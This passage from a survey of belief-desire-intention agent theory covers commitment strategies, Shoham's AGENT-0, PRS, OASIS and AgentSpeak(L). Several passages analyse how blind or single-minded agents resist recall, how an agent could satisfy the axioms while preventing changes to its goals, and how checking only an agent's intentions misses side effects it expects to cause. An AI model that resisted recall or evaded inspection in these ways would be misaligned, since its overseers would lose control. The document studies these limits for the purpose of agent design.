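They connect the three attitudes by a condition called strong realism. For every tree that fits the agent's beliefs, there has to be a goal tree that consists of the same tree or part of it. Each goal tree must in turn contain an intention tree. The agent starts with all the futures it believes are open, keeps those it wants, and from these keeps the ones it has committed itself to. Two axioms follow, where α says that some path is available:

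GOAL(α) → BEL(α)

INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)

The robot can intend to deliver the parcel only if delivery is among its goals and it believes that it has some way of succeeding. It does not have to believe that it will succeed.

Cohen and Levesque's own realism condition instead requires every goal-accessible world to be one that the agent believes possible, so the agent has everything it believes as a goal. An agent that expects the sun to rise has the sunrise as a goal, though it would never act to bring it about. Rao and Georgeff regarded this as overcommitment. By 1995, they had also described weak realism, under which an agent cannot desire something if it believes the opposite is inevitable. They counted twelve possible systems of this general kind and thought that different agents might need different ones.

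A further axiom requires an agent to act on any intention to do a single basic action now. Acting here means trying, because the surroundings determine whether the attempt works. Rao and Georgeff distinguish failing from not trying, since a failed attempt, such as a bungled bank robbery, still changes the world and may force the agent to replan. Another axiom prevents endless postponement by requiring the agent to give up every intention eventually, whether or not it has succeeded.

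### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

A separate rule, which Rao and Georgeff call a commitment strategy, determines when the agent may give up an intention. They write three such strategies as axioms, in which A U B means that A stays true until B becomes true.

Blind commitment:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) )

Single-minded commitment:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )

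Open-minded commitment:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)) )

A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops its intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent drops its intention when it believes it has succeeded or when success is no longer one of its goals.

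Suppose three delivery robots, one of each kind, set off with identical parcels. At noon each recipient cancels the order, and each robot is designed to drop the goal of delivering its parcel when this happens, if its commitment strategy allows. At half past twelve a lorry crushes any parcel still on the road.

| Robot | After the cancellation | After the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps going | Keeps going |
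| Single-minded | Keeps going | Stops |
| Open-minded | Stops | Has already stopped |

Under strong realism, a robot that intends to deliver a parcel must believe that it still can. As long as the blind robot keeps its intention, it therefore cannot accept that the crushed parcel is beyond delivery. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff describe a blind agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. Their 1991 axioms also imply that the robot will eventually believe that it delivered the parcel, because it has to give up the intention eventually and may do so only when it believes that it has succeeded.

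The single-minded robot gives up its intention to deliver the parcel if it comes to believe that delivery is impossible, but not if the delivery is cancelled. Under the same realism condition, it could not keep the intention without the goal, so its commitment to the intention also preserves the goal. To recall the robot, an operator would have to convince it that delivery was no longer possible, perhaps by taking the parcel away.

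The open-minded robot is easier to recall. Under strong realism, it cannot intend delivery once delivery is not among its goals, which is a firmer guarantee than Cohen and Levesque's reason clause provides. But the axiom refers only to the robot's own goals, so the designer still has to decide whether a message from the recipient or an order from the operator changes them. With Cohen and Levesque's definition, the designer can write the recipient's wishes directly into q. Neither logic is enough for corrigibility, because an agent could satisfy all the axioms while preventing anyone from changing its goals or its beliefs about q.

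Branching time also closes the loophole about the river. Until the robot lets go of the parcel, there is still a path on which it delivers the parcel, so a single-minded robot has no grounds for giving up before then. If the robot believes it cannot both deliver the parcel and throw it away, strong realism prevents it from intending both. But the axioms do not prevent the robot from doing things it does not intend.

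According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent is a single-minded agent whose beliefs are always true, and their agent with a reason is an open-minded agent whose beliefs are always true. Rao and Georgeff also suggest an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. A robot of this kind would stop when its goal changed, but it would not look for another route while its chosen route remained possible.

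Their paper deliberately leaves out how an agent forms intentions and when it should reconsider them. None of the three strategies therefore covers Rosie's discovery that the contrast was turned off, because replacing the tube was still possible and the axioms do not specify when the robot should start comparing repairs.

### The patient at the dentist

The side-effect problem is how a logic of intention can let an agent intend an action without intending every consequence it expects. A woman who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. If the filling turns out to be painless, she will not ask the dentist to hurt her some other way. Goals in both logics are closed under implication, so an agent that has φ and φ → ψ as goals also has ψ as a goal. A logic of intention must therefore let the woman believe "if the dentist fills the tooth,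 it will hurt" without making that implication one of her goals.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a patient who wants a tooth filled and is certain that the filling will hurt has pain as one of her goals, because all her goal-accessible worlds are worlds she believes possible, and the filling hurts in each of them. She still doesn't intend the pain, because an intention requires a persistent goal, which she would keep until she believed that it had been achieved or never would be. If she hears that the dentist may use an anaesthetic, she is no longer certain that the filling will hurt, so pain drops out of her goals before she believes either of those things.

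This solution works only if she changes her mind. Rao and Georgeff object that the problem returns if she always believes that fillings hurt. Creel's 2005 thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, which has the same title as the later paper, seems to contradict them. It includes even this case among those in which a side effect need not become a persistent goal.

The two claims are compatible because the implication has exceptions. If the woman is already in pain, she does not believe that pain has yet to come, so her pain does not meet the first clause of the definition. If the dentist finds that the tooth cannot be filled, she may drop pain as a goal without believing that she will never feel any. But in the ordinary case, she arrives free of pain, remains certain that the filling will hurt, and has it done. Her pain then meets every condition for a persistent goal, as Rao and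 Georgeff complained. Creel and colleagues concede that "some vestige" of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their revision.

Rao and Georgeff solve the problem by allowing extra goal trees. Every tree that fits the woman's beliefs must contain a goal tree, but she may also have goal trees that correspond to nothing she believes possible. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. The filling takes place in all her goal trees but the pain in only some, so only the filling is a goal. By the same construction, she can intend the filling without intending the pain, however firmly she believes that fillings hurt. She can still use that belief when she plans, for example by taking a strong painkiller with her.

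Their logic gives the right answer in every version of the case. The explanation is less convincing, because the extra tree represents a painless filling that the woman considers impossible, and it is hard to find anything in her mind that corresponds to that tree.

Because of this distinction, someone who checks an agent by reading only its intentions may miss damage the agent expects to cause. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the delivery robot can expect to crush a flower bed on its way to the door without intending to. An inspector would also have to check the robot's beliefs about what its intended actions will cause.

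### Success without effort

The computer scientist Munindar Singh found that Cohen and Levesque's logic makes some goals come true too easily. In his example, which Creel quotes, an agent has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor at the time, be on top of Mount Everest. The agent never comes to believe that this will never happen, and whenever it believes that Kohl is on the summit, it is right. Cohen and Levesque's theorem then implies that Kohl will get there, even if neither he nor the agent does anything to bring this about.

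The conclusion depends on their assumption that no agent keeps an unachieved goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop this goal. Since it never believes that the goal is hopeless, it can drop it only after coming to believe that Kohl is on the summit, and that belief is assumed to be true.

Rao and Georgeff had already noticed a similar weakness in their own theorems about success. Their proofs don't use the axiom connecting intentions to actions, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They therefore added a theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions. If the agent continues to believe after each action that it can succeed, it will eventually believe that it has succeeded. They expect this condition to hold in a world without surprises, but they were designing agents for worlds where surprises occur.

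Creel and colleagues repair Cohen and Levesque's theory by assuming that a committed agent eventually has a plan that it believes will achieve its goal and begins to carry it out, unless it comes to believe that the goal is hopeless.

They also deal with two other problems that Singh found. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is not yet achieved, so a lumberjack who has just swung an axe cannot intend to swing it again straight away. Creel and colleagues have the agent intend an outcome along with the action, so each stroke is meant to produce a deeper cut than the last. Singh also showed that an agent could not work on two intentions at once unless it knew in advance how their steps would alternate. To solve this, Creel and colleagues separate weak intentions, which need no complete plan, from strong ones, which the agent is carrying out now. This brings the theory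 closer to Bratman, who expected plans to be partial.

### Agents that believe too much

By axiom K, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and a further rule makes it believe every logical truth. Logicians call this logical omniscience. If the delivery robot knew the length of every road and the addresses of a thousand recipients, it would also know the shortest route that visited them all, which a real computer might take a very long time to find. The rule about logical truths also applies to goals and intentions, so the robot intends that the parcel either will or will not arrive.

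This is awkward for a theory of resource-bounded agents, because the agents in these logics draw every conclusion instantly. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem and mention a partial remedy, a weaker semantics that drops K and the rule about logical truths, but they keep the usual semantics.

A defender can reply that the logic is a specification, not a program. Creel says that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory for people designing agents and did not expect the agents to reason with it. A designer can require a robot to keep its intention until it believes it has succeeded, without making it deduce every consequence of the road map. This reply works for the commitment axioms, which concern when the agent drops an intention, but less well for strong realism and the other consistency conditions, because a program may be unable to check in reasonable time whether its intentions conflict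 with anything its beliefs imply.

### From the logics to programs

People who built systems had a more practical objection, that the logics took too much computation to use and lacked complete axiomatisations, meaning sets of axioms and rules from which one can derive every sentence that is true in all the models. Rao and Georgeff listed this in 1995 as one of the two main criticisms of their approach. They responded by giving up some of what the logic could express and building a practical interpreter that kept the main ideas.

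Logicians also worked on this problem. Creel and colleagues report that Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin simplified Cohen and Levesque's logic in 2004 and gave their version a complete set of axioms. This version deals with whole sentences rather than individual objects, and it defines intention without mentioning actions. Other researchers turned to model checking, in which a program searches the possible runs of a system for violations of a formula.

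Even a complete set of axioms does not specify what a programmer should build. Creel cites Michael Wooldridge's complaint that nothing in an agent's architecture corresponds to the possible worlds. A robot's memory holds a list of addresses and a half-finished plan, not a set of infinite trees, and the logic provides no procedure for converting one into the other.

The gap is especially wide when an agent has to change its intentions. The commitment axioms describe when an intention may end, but an agent that drops one intention often has to adjust several others. Yoav Shoham proposed treating beliefs and intentions as two databases that a program must keep consistent with each other, and Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham developed rules for revising the two together. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, places Shoham's work among the theory-based approaches,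 which describe rational revision but usually give no practical way to do it. The methods in its practice-based group run on real agents but pay less attention to whether the resulting intentions are the best available.

Leask illustrates the problem with a Mars rover that intends to collect several rocks and put them in a bin. On the way it sees another interesting rock. Before adopting an intention to collect it, the rover has to work out whether it can reach the rock and whether there will be room for it, and if not, which of the other rocks to give up. The rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder, so the rover drops the new intention. Later its wheels slip, and one sample falls into the bin while another lands on the ground. The rover should drop its intention to deposit the first sample, because it is already in the bin. It should keep its intention to deposit the second, but now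 has to pick that sample up first.

A single-minded agent would handle the boulder and the accidental deposit correctly. Choosing which rock to leave behind is harder, because several revisions are possible and none of the commitment axioms ranks them.

GROVE ranks them by comparing possible futures. The program starts from the agent's goals and stored plans and works out the possible sequences of steps for carrying them out. It combines the sequences for different goals, discards those the agent could not execute, and chooses the one it ranks highest. There may be too many combinations to examine, so Leask also describes a bounded version that samples some of them, and states conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational course of action.

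Leask holds that an agent should not abandon an intention without rational cause, but he counts a preferable, incompatible alternative as such a cause, even if the agent has already made progress. This brings back much of the expected-utility model. Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent and Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent would both keep the old intention. A GROVE agent would switch, so its intentions do less to stop it from pursuing whatever it currently ranks highest. It still differs from an unrestricted maximiser in that it compares only the courses of action it can assemble from its stored plans.

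## 1993–1996: Programming agents by their mental states, and two notions of agency

A programmer who builds an agent out of beliefs and commitments has to decide which parts of the computer's memory count as each. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, built these categories into a programming language. He calls something an agent if people view its state as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. On this definition, a machine becomes an agent when somebody chooses to analyse and control it in these mental terms.

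Almost anything could qualify as an agent. One could treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can pass current whenever it likes, but does so only when it believes that people want it to. Flicking the switch would tell it what they want. Shoham finds this description coherent but useless, because everyone already has a simpler, mechanical explanation. Few people understand a robot or an operating system that well, so mental terms may be the most convenient way to describe one.

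### When a program state counts as a belief

Shoham did not want programmers to attach mental labels at random. If the labels were arbitrary, a programmer could swap "belief" and "commitment" and nothing would change. He sets three conditions for calling some component of a machine a belief:

- There is a precise theory of belief, with a clear semantics, that roughly matches the everyday meaning of the word.
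- Somebody has shown that the component obeys the theory.
- Somebody has shown that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine.

The light switch fails the last condition. Shoham's example of success comes from computer networks, where engineers naturally say things like "processor B won't send its next message, because it knows that processor A doesn't yet know the network is back up". Researchers made such reasoning exact with a logic of knowledge. Each possible world is a possible state of the whole network, and a processor knows whatever is true in every state in which its own memory would be the same as it is now. Knowledge defined this way satisfies the logic's axioms, and researchers used the logic to prove that message protocols had certain properties. In this case, at least, possible worlds correspond to something in the machine, a connection that Wooldridge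 complained was missing from the logics of intention.

This logic still matches everyday knowledge only loosely, because it too makes its agents logically omniscient. Shoham thinks this is harmless when the inferences take so little time that it can be ignored, but that it would make the logic useless for studying cryptographic protocols, which are secure only because some conclusions take too long to work out.

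### Agents as a kind of object

Programmers already had object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that hold data, send one another messages and respond to messages in their own ways. Shoham presents agent-oriented programming as a restricted form of it:

| | Object-oriented | Agent-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Object | Agent |
| What its state contains | Anything | Beliefs, commitments, capabilities, choices and so on |
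| How computation proceeds | Objects pass messages and respond to them | Agents pass messages and respond to them |
| Types of message | Any | Inform, request, offer, promise, decline and so on |
| Constraints on responses | None | Honesty, consistency and so on |

The restrictions give a programmer some information about an agent that somebody else wrote. If the agent is honest and consistent, its promises are some guide to what it will do.

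Shoham's basic attitudes are belief and commitment, which he also calls obligation. He adds capability, which he does not regard as strictly mental. An agent's beliefs must be consistent with one another, and so must its commitments. It commits itself only to what it believes it can do and will do. Shoham deliberately leaves out desire because he thinks programmers can make good use of agents without assuming that the agents act in their own interests. His agents are not BDI agents in the full sense, because they have decisions but no record of the purpose of those decisions.

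### Who can release a robot from a promise

In the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, when an agent drops an intention depends on its own beliefs and goals. Shoham's commitments are always made to somebody, who has a say in when they end.

He illustrates this with an imaginary car factory. Calvin is a welding robot, Alfred handles regular orders, Brenda handles special orders, and a program named Dashiel coordinates the plant. At eight in the morning Alfred asks Calvin to promise to weld ten car bodies that day, and Calvin agrees. Calvin fits in an urgent car for Brenda between two of Alfred's.

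At a quarter past twelve, Brenda asks for four more. Calvin replies that this would conflict with its commitment to Alfred, who still has six cars waiting. Brenda asks Alfred to release Calvin, and he refuses. She then appeals to Dashiel, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows.

Shoham gives only informal guidelines for how long a commitment lasts. It persists by default, but ends if the party it was made to releases the agent, or if the agent realises that it can no longer do what it promised. The agent cannot withdraw on its own initiative. Dashiel's order fits neither condition. Shoham offers the two conditions tentatively, as examples, so there is room for another, but he gives no rule about who may overrule whom.

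He defines a decision as a commitment that an agent makes to itself. The agent can change its mind freely because it can release itself from the commitment, but the definition gives nobody else that power. Alfred can call off a robot that is welding because it promised him it would, but not one that decided to weld on its own. To let an operator halt everything, a designer would need to add a rule of authority that covers decisions as well as promises.

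### AGENT-0

Shoham and his colleagues implemented a deliberately simple language, AGENT-0. Its interpreter, the program that runs the agent, repeats two steps at regular intervals, which might be ten milliseconds or an hour. It first reads new messages and updates the agent's beliefs and commitments, then carries out the commitments due at that time. Shoham assumes that each round finishes before the next begins, which sets aside the problem of limited time.

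The programmer lists what the agent can do and what it believes at the start, and then writes rules for making commitments. A rule for the delivery robot might be:

`(COMMIT (?a REQUEST ?action) (B (now (customer ?a))) (?a ?action))`

The question marks indicate variables and B stands for belief. If someone requests an action and the robot believes this person is now a customer, the robot makes a commitment to that person to perform it. Before adding the commitment, the interpreter checks that the robot is capable of the action and has not committed to refrain from it.

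AGENT-0 has three types of message:

- **INFORM** passes on a fact. The receiving agent always believes it and discards any belief that contradicts it.
- **REQUEST** asks for an action. The agent commits itself only if one of its rules applies.
- **UNREQUEST** withdraws a request. The interpreter deletes the matching commitment if there is one.

The programmer specifies how an AGENT-0 agent acquires commitments, but the interpreter handles their deletion, so nobody can write an agent that ignores a withdrawn request. For a commitment made to a user, this guarantee is stronger than any the commitment axioms provide, because it does not depend on what the agent wants or whether the message convinces it.

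An agent can also lose a commitment when its beliefs change, because the interpreter then deletes commitments to actions that the agent can no longer perform. Suppose that Calvin can weld regular cars only while it believes that their parts are in stock. If Brenda told Calvin that the parts had run out, Calvin would believe her, the interpreter would delete Calvin's commitments to Alfred, and Calvin would be free to weld her cars. Shoham recommends that an agent tell the other party when a commitment is deleted this way, but AGENT-0 does not require it.

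Agents in this language can commit only to actions they can perform directly. Calvin can promise to weld at nine o'clock but not to have ten cars ready by evening, because it would have to work out how to do that. Facts cannot contain "and" or "or", which makes it quick to check whether a new fact contradicts an old one.

### The Procedural Reasoning System

Georgeff had already worked on agents that could pursue a goal in several steps. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which he and Amy Lansky used to control a mobile robot called Flakey. They were then at SRI International, where Israel and Pollack also worked, and they credited discussions with Bratman, Cohen, Israel and Pollack, among others.

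Most planning programs of the time worked out a whole sequence of actions before starting to act. Georgeff and Lansky point out that someone driving to the airport learns much of what she needs on the way, such as which lane to take and when to slow down. Planning from scratch is also slow, and people have been taught many useful procedures.

PRS has four stores, which an interpreter manages:

- A database holds the system's current beliefs.
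- A set of goals describes behaviour the system should produce. A goal can be to achieve something, to test whether it is true, or to keep it true.
- A plan library holds procedures, which Georgeff and Lansky call knowledge areas. Each has a body that lists the steps and an invocation condition that specifies when the procedure is useful.
- A process stack holds the procedures the system is currently carrying out. These are its intentions.

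The steps in a procedure are usually subgoals. Flakey's procedure for going to a room is to plan a path, leave its present room and follow the path. PRS looks for a procedure for leaving the room only when the robot reaches that step. The robot therefore acts on plans that are still partial, as Bratman expected people to do.

An invocation condition can refer to a goal, a belief or both, so a new belief can start a procedure that serves none of the robot's existing goals. In the test scenario, Flakey is an astronaut's assistant on a space station. On its way to fetch a wrench, it detects a warning light for one of the station's jets, and this new belief triggers the procedure for a jet fault. Other procedures, which operate on the system's own goals and intentions, rank the fault above the wrench. Flakey deals with the fault and then resumes fetching the wrench.

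IRMA would have handled the warning light with its opportunity analyser and filter override. As Georgeff and Lansky describe it, PRS has no compatibility filter. Instead, how easily a new event can interrupt an intention depends on the priority-setting procedures the programmer writes.

The real Flakey planned routes, steered along corridors, avoided obstacles and interrupted its journeys to diagnose jet faults using procedures from NASA's space shuttle. A person typed in the fault reports. The test demonstrated that the design worked but did not compare PRS with other ways of controlling the robot.

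### The interpreter loop

By 1995 Rao and Georgeff could describe the common pattern behind PRS and similar systems as a short loop. The agent has stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, and a queue of events it has noticed. After setting up its initial state, it repeats seven steps:

1. `option-generator` reads the event queue and lists the options. If the delivery robot has just received a new order, collecting that parcel might be one of them.
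2. `deliberate` selects some of the options.
3. `update-intentions` adds the selected options to the agent's intentions.
4. `execute` performs a single basic action if one of the intentions calls for it now.
5. `get-new-external-events` adds to the queue whatever has happened outside during this round.
6. `drop-successful-attitudes` removes desires that the agent has achieved and intentions that it has fulfilled.
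7. `drop-impossible-attitudes` removes desires and intentions that it can no longer achieve.

The last two steps drop an intention when it has succeeded or become impossible, as single-minded commitment requires. A cancelled order is neither, so these steps will not remove the intention to deliver the parcel. The cancellation enters the queue as an event, and the agent stops only if, in the next round, the option generator lists stopping as an option and the deliberation step selects it. The loop therefore handles a stop order like any other event unless the designer specifies otherwise. Even an agent that always obeys may perform one more action before stopping if the order arrives after it has read the queue.

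The loop also leaves open how the agent deliberates. Rao and Georgeff name two possible methods: maximising expected utility, and maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An agent that runs this loop can therefore maximise expected utility whenever it deliberates, as an IRMA agent can.

Rao and Georgeff call the loop an idealisation. If the agent had to prove what followed from its beliefs, it might never finish, and the world would change in the meantime. They simplify the loop in three ways to get a program that runs.

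The agent stores only simple beliefs about the present, with no "or" or "if". The robot can believe that the parcel is in the van but not that it is either in the van or at the depot. This largely avoids the logics' problem of logical omniscience, because a list of simple facts has hardly any further consequences.

A plan library holds the agent's knowledge about how to achieve things. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition that must be true before the agent can use it, and a body of actions and subgoals. The agent looks for a suitable plan in the library instead of inventing one.

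Each of the agent's intentions is a stack of plans, and the agent keeps no separate list of sentences describing its intentions. When the agent adopts a plan, the interpreter puts that plan on a stack. When a step of the plan is a subgoal, the interpreter puts a plan for the subgoal on top. The agent can have several intentions, running side by side or waiting for something to happen.

An optional step controls how closely the agent monitors its own intentions. The step holds back reports of changes to those intentions until the end of the round, then passes on only the ones the designer selects. The option generator cannot respond to changes that are not reported to it, so designers can use this step to make an agent more or less committed.

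According to Rao and Georgeff, a system can fit a BDI description without storing beliefs, desires and intentions separately. They prefer separate stores because these help when the system has to communicate with people or other programs, and because they expect a system with separate stores to be easier to build, maintain and verify. They do not claim that rational behaviour requires separate stores.

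### Landing aircraft at Sydney

OASIS, an air traffic management system, was the most demanding test that Rao and Georgeff described in 1995. The project was public by 1991, when *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (Australian Aviation) reported questions about it in the federal Parliament. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes how it worked.

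At busy Australian airports, a controller called the Flow Director decides the order in which aircraft land and asks pilots to change speed or path, or to circle. In good weather Sydney could land up to 60 aircraft an hour on two crossing runways, but some other runway combinations allowed only 12. OASIS calculated landing orders and recommended which instructions to give pilots. The Flow Director chose among the recommendations and could overrule them all.

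OASIS gave each approaching aircraft its own agent, which predicted when the aircraft would arrive, compared the prediction with radar reports and planned how to meet the assigned landing time. Other agents handled matters that affected every aircraft, such as the wind and the landing order. In all, up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once.

The sequencer, the agent responsible for the landing order, searched for the order with the least delay or cost. There was not always time to find the best one, so Ljungberg and Lucas used a search method that could be interrupted. When interrupted, it returned the best order it had found so far, with any aircraft it had not yet placed at the end.

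In one example, aircraft share a single runway and must land at least three minutes apart. Aircraft S1, N and S2 would land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03 if nobody intervened. OASIS assigns them 01:00, 01:03 and 01:06. S1 has to speed up, N is delayed by one minute and S2 by three, a total of four minutes. If S1 kept its original time, the other two would have to land a minute later and the total delay would be six minutes.

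The Flow Director slows N from 300 to 280 knots. N then passes a radio beacon a minute late. Its agent notices and recommends going back to 300 knots, which will still get N to the runway at 01:03, so the sequencer does not need to do anything. If N had been too late to recover, its agent would have asked for a new landing time, and S2 would have needed one too.

According to Rao and Georgeff, the sequencer was single-minded. It kept to its chosen landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its landing time. They note that classical decision theory would require a new calculation after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land on schedule.

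They argued that recalculating takes time, during which the situation may change again. The example suggests another reason not to recalculate after every change. Suppose the wind changes so that N could land at 00:58 without slowing down, while the other two aircraft are unaffected. The best order would now be N at 00:58, S1 at 01:01 and S2 at 01:04, with a total delay of one minute, compared with eight under the existing order, five of them for N. But S1's pilot has already been asked to speed up and would now have to slow down again. Ljungberg and Lucas mention that Flow Directors avoid asking an aircraft to delay after asking it to hurry. Recalculating after every change in the wind could produce many such reversals.

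A maximiser could take this into account if its designer included a penalty for changing instructions. It might then decide that avoiding seven minutes of delay justified one awkward call to a pilot. The single-minded sequencer would not make this comparison, since N could still land at 01:03. Its commitment saves calculation and spares pilots and controllers some confusion, but it sometimes lengthens delays.

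An undated description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, reports that the prototype successfully completed operational tests at Sydney in April 1995 and that a commercial version was due in late 1997. Neither it nor Rao and Georgeff's paper reports how much the system reduced delays, or how it would have performed if it had recalculated more often. The trial is good evidence that a large BDI system could keep up with live radar data, but weak evidence that single-minded commitment was the best policy. It provides no evidence about what such a system would do without a person choosing its instructions.

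Rao and Georgeff give one figure for the convenience of the approach. In an air-combat simulation, replacing pilot rules written in FORTRAN with BDI plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

### AgentSpeak(L)

The working systems had grown complicated, and it was hard to relate them to the logics. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small language meant to capture the essentials of PRS and its successor dMARS in a form simple enough for mathematical study. These three plans would let the delivery robot take a parcel P to a house H:

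```
+!delivered(P, H) : holding(P)  <- !at(H); hand_over(P).
+!at(H)           : open(north) <- drive(north, H).
+!at(H)           : open(south) <- drive(south, H).
```

The part before the colon is the triggering event. The exclamation mark indicates a goal to achieve, and the plus sign means the agent has just acquired it. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, which the agent must believe before it can use the plan. The steps come after the arrow.

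Suppose the robot is holding parcel 7, believes that both roads are open, and acquires the goal of delivering the parcel to 12 Elm Street. The program then runs as follows:

1. The interpreter finds that the first plan matches the new goal. The robot believes that it is holding the parcel, so the interpreter adopts the plan as an intention.
2. The plan's first step is the subgoal of being at 12 Elm Street. The interpreter posts this as a new event, and the intention waits.
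3. The second and third plans both match the subgoal, and both contexts are true. The interpreter picks the northern route and puts that plan on top of the first.
4. The robot drives north to the house.
5. The interpreter removes the finished driving plan and returns to the first plan. The robot hands over the parcel, and the intention is complete.

The robot chooses a road only when it needs one, at the third step. If the northern road closed before then, only the southern plan would be usable. If it closed later, the robot would still set off north, because the interpreter checks a plan's context only when it adopts the plan.

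The interpreter chooses which event to deal with next, which usable plan to adopt and which intention to advance. Rao left all three choices to functions that the programmer supplies. The function that chooses between the two roads could take the first plan in the file or calculate expected utilities.

AgentSpeak(L) has no separate store of desires. A goal exists only as an event or as a step in a plan, so an agent written in the language is already dealing with every desire it has. The agent also cannot compare a new intention with the reasons for an old one, because its only record of those reasons is the stack of plans.

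In this language, an agent stays committed to an intention because nothing takes it off the stack. If the recipient cancels the order while the robot is driving, the cancellation is a new event, which at most starts a second intention beside the first. The robot carries on to Elm Street unless the programmer has provided a way to stop it.

*Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* later gave a more detailed formal model of the language and identified omissions in Rao's version. Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner developed the best-known successor, an interpreter called Jason. It lets programmers write plans for when a goal fails, such as trying the southern road if the northern one turns out to be blocked. It also has built-in actions for dropping an intention, so a plan that responds to a cancellation can call off the delivery.

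JACK came from the same Melbourne institute as OASIS, but by a more commercial route. According to Levick's *AOS drives AI innovation* (2023), the company AOS emerged from the institute, worked on air-combat modelling for the Australian defence department and released JACK in 1997. Other BDI languages followed, including 3APL, 2APL and GOAL. Many of them are so similar that programmers have trouble telling how they differ.

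### The weak and strong notions of agency

By the mid-1990s people were using "agent" for Calvin, OASIS, email-sorting programs and on-screen cartoon assistants. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" was for AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) responded in *Intelligent agents* by separating two notions of agency.

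On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention from people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its surroundings and responds in time to changes in them.
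- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals as well as responding to events.

Under the strong notion, an agent has these properties, and its designers also conceive of it or build it using concepts usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings cite Shoham's work as an example. In his lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge associates the weak notion mainly with people who build software agents and the strong notion mainly with artificial intelligence.

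A thermostat, a Unix process and a coding agent of 2026 show what the two notions of agency include. The Unix process is a background program that checks for new email and displays an icon when some arrives. The coding agent uses a language model to edit files, run tests and report to a user.

| | Thermostat | Mail watcher | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its permissions |
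| Social ability | No | Hardly any | Yes, it exchanges messages with its user |
| Reactivity | Yes | Yes | Yes, it responds when a test fails |
| Pro-activeness | Doubtful | No | Yes, it looks for another repair |
| Mental states in the design | No | No | Depends on how its designers built it |

Wooldridge and Jennings suggest picturing a weak agent as something like a Unix process that has all four properties. The mail watcher lacks at least one of them. It is less clear that the thermostat does, because a newer model that exchanges messages with the boiler and starts heating early so that the house is warm by seven arguably has all four.

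The coding agent clearly meets the weak notion of agency, but whether it meets the strong one is harder to settle. Its designers may have given it a file headed "plan", but to satisfy Shoham's conditions, someone would have to show that the file's contents persist and guide what the agent does, as a theory of intention requires. If the file often has no effect on what the language model does, the label is as arbitrary as the ones Shoham warned against.

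### Whether the notions admit too much

Critics can object that the strong notion excludes almost nothing, because anyone can conceive of a light switch in mental terms. Wooldridge and Jennings reply with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which people take when they predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. They propose that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires this stance. A light switch is not an agent by this definition, because it has a simpler description that doesn't mention beliefs or desires.

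This excludes the switch, but it makes agency depend partly on what the observer knows. The better someone understands how a program works, the less they need to talk about its beliefs. A coding agent could count as an agent for its user but not for an engineer who had traced every step of its computation. The difference may be small for very complicated systems, since even a complete technical description can be too long to use.

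The weak notion has trouble with pro-activeness. In *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, Barnard and Simon (2003) observe that in the broadest sense an agent is anything that helps to explain a change, which includes glaciers and forest fires. People usually use the word more narrowly, for things that pursue goals. A glacier and a football player can both uproot a young tree, but only the player could be doing it on purpose.

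Barnard and Simon find no reliable way to draw this line from behaviour, because an action can look purposeful without being so. Modellers who decide for themselves which actions have a purpose will probably leave out some real agents, but accepting every action that looks purposeful will let in too many things. Barnard and Simon conclude that a system must be able to represent a goal to pursue one. That rules out the glacier but may not rule out the thermostat, whose dial is set to the temperature it maintains.

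Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a formal definition to separate software agents from ordinary programs. Wooldridge and Jennings thought disagreement about the word "agent" hardly mattered as long as people were building useful systems, although they worried that it might become a "noise" term that anybody could apply to anything.

Neither notion includes utility. Wooldridge and Jennings list rationality among further attributes an agent may have, alongside the ability to move around a network and the assumption that it will not knowingly pass on false information. They define a rational agent roughly as one that acts to achieve its goals, and not to prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs allow. This definition does not require an agent to weigh outcomes by probability or look for the best available action. Shoham mentions probability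 and utility only as a natural direction for future work.

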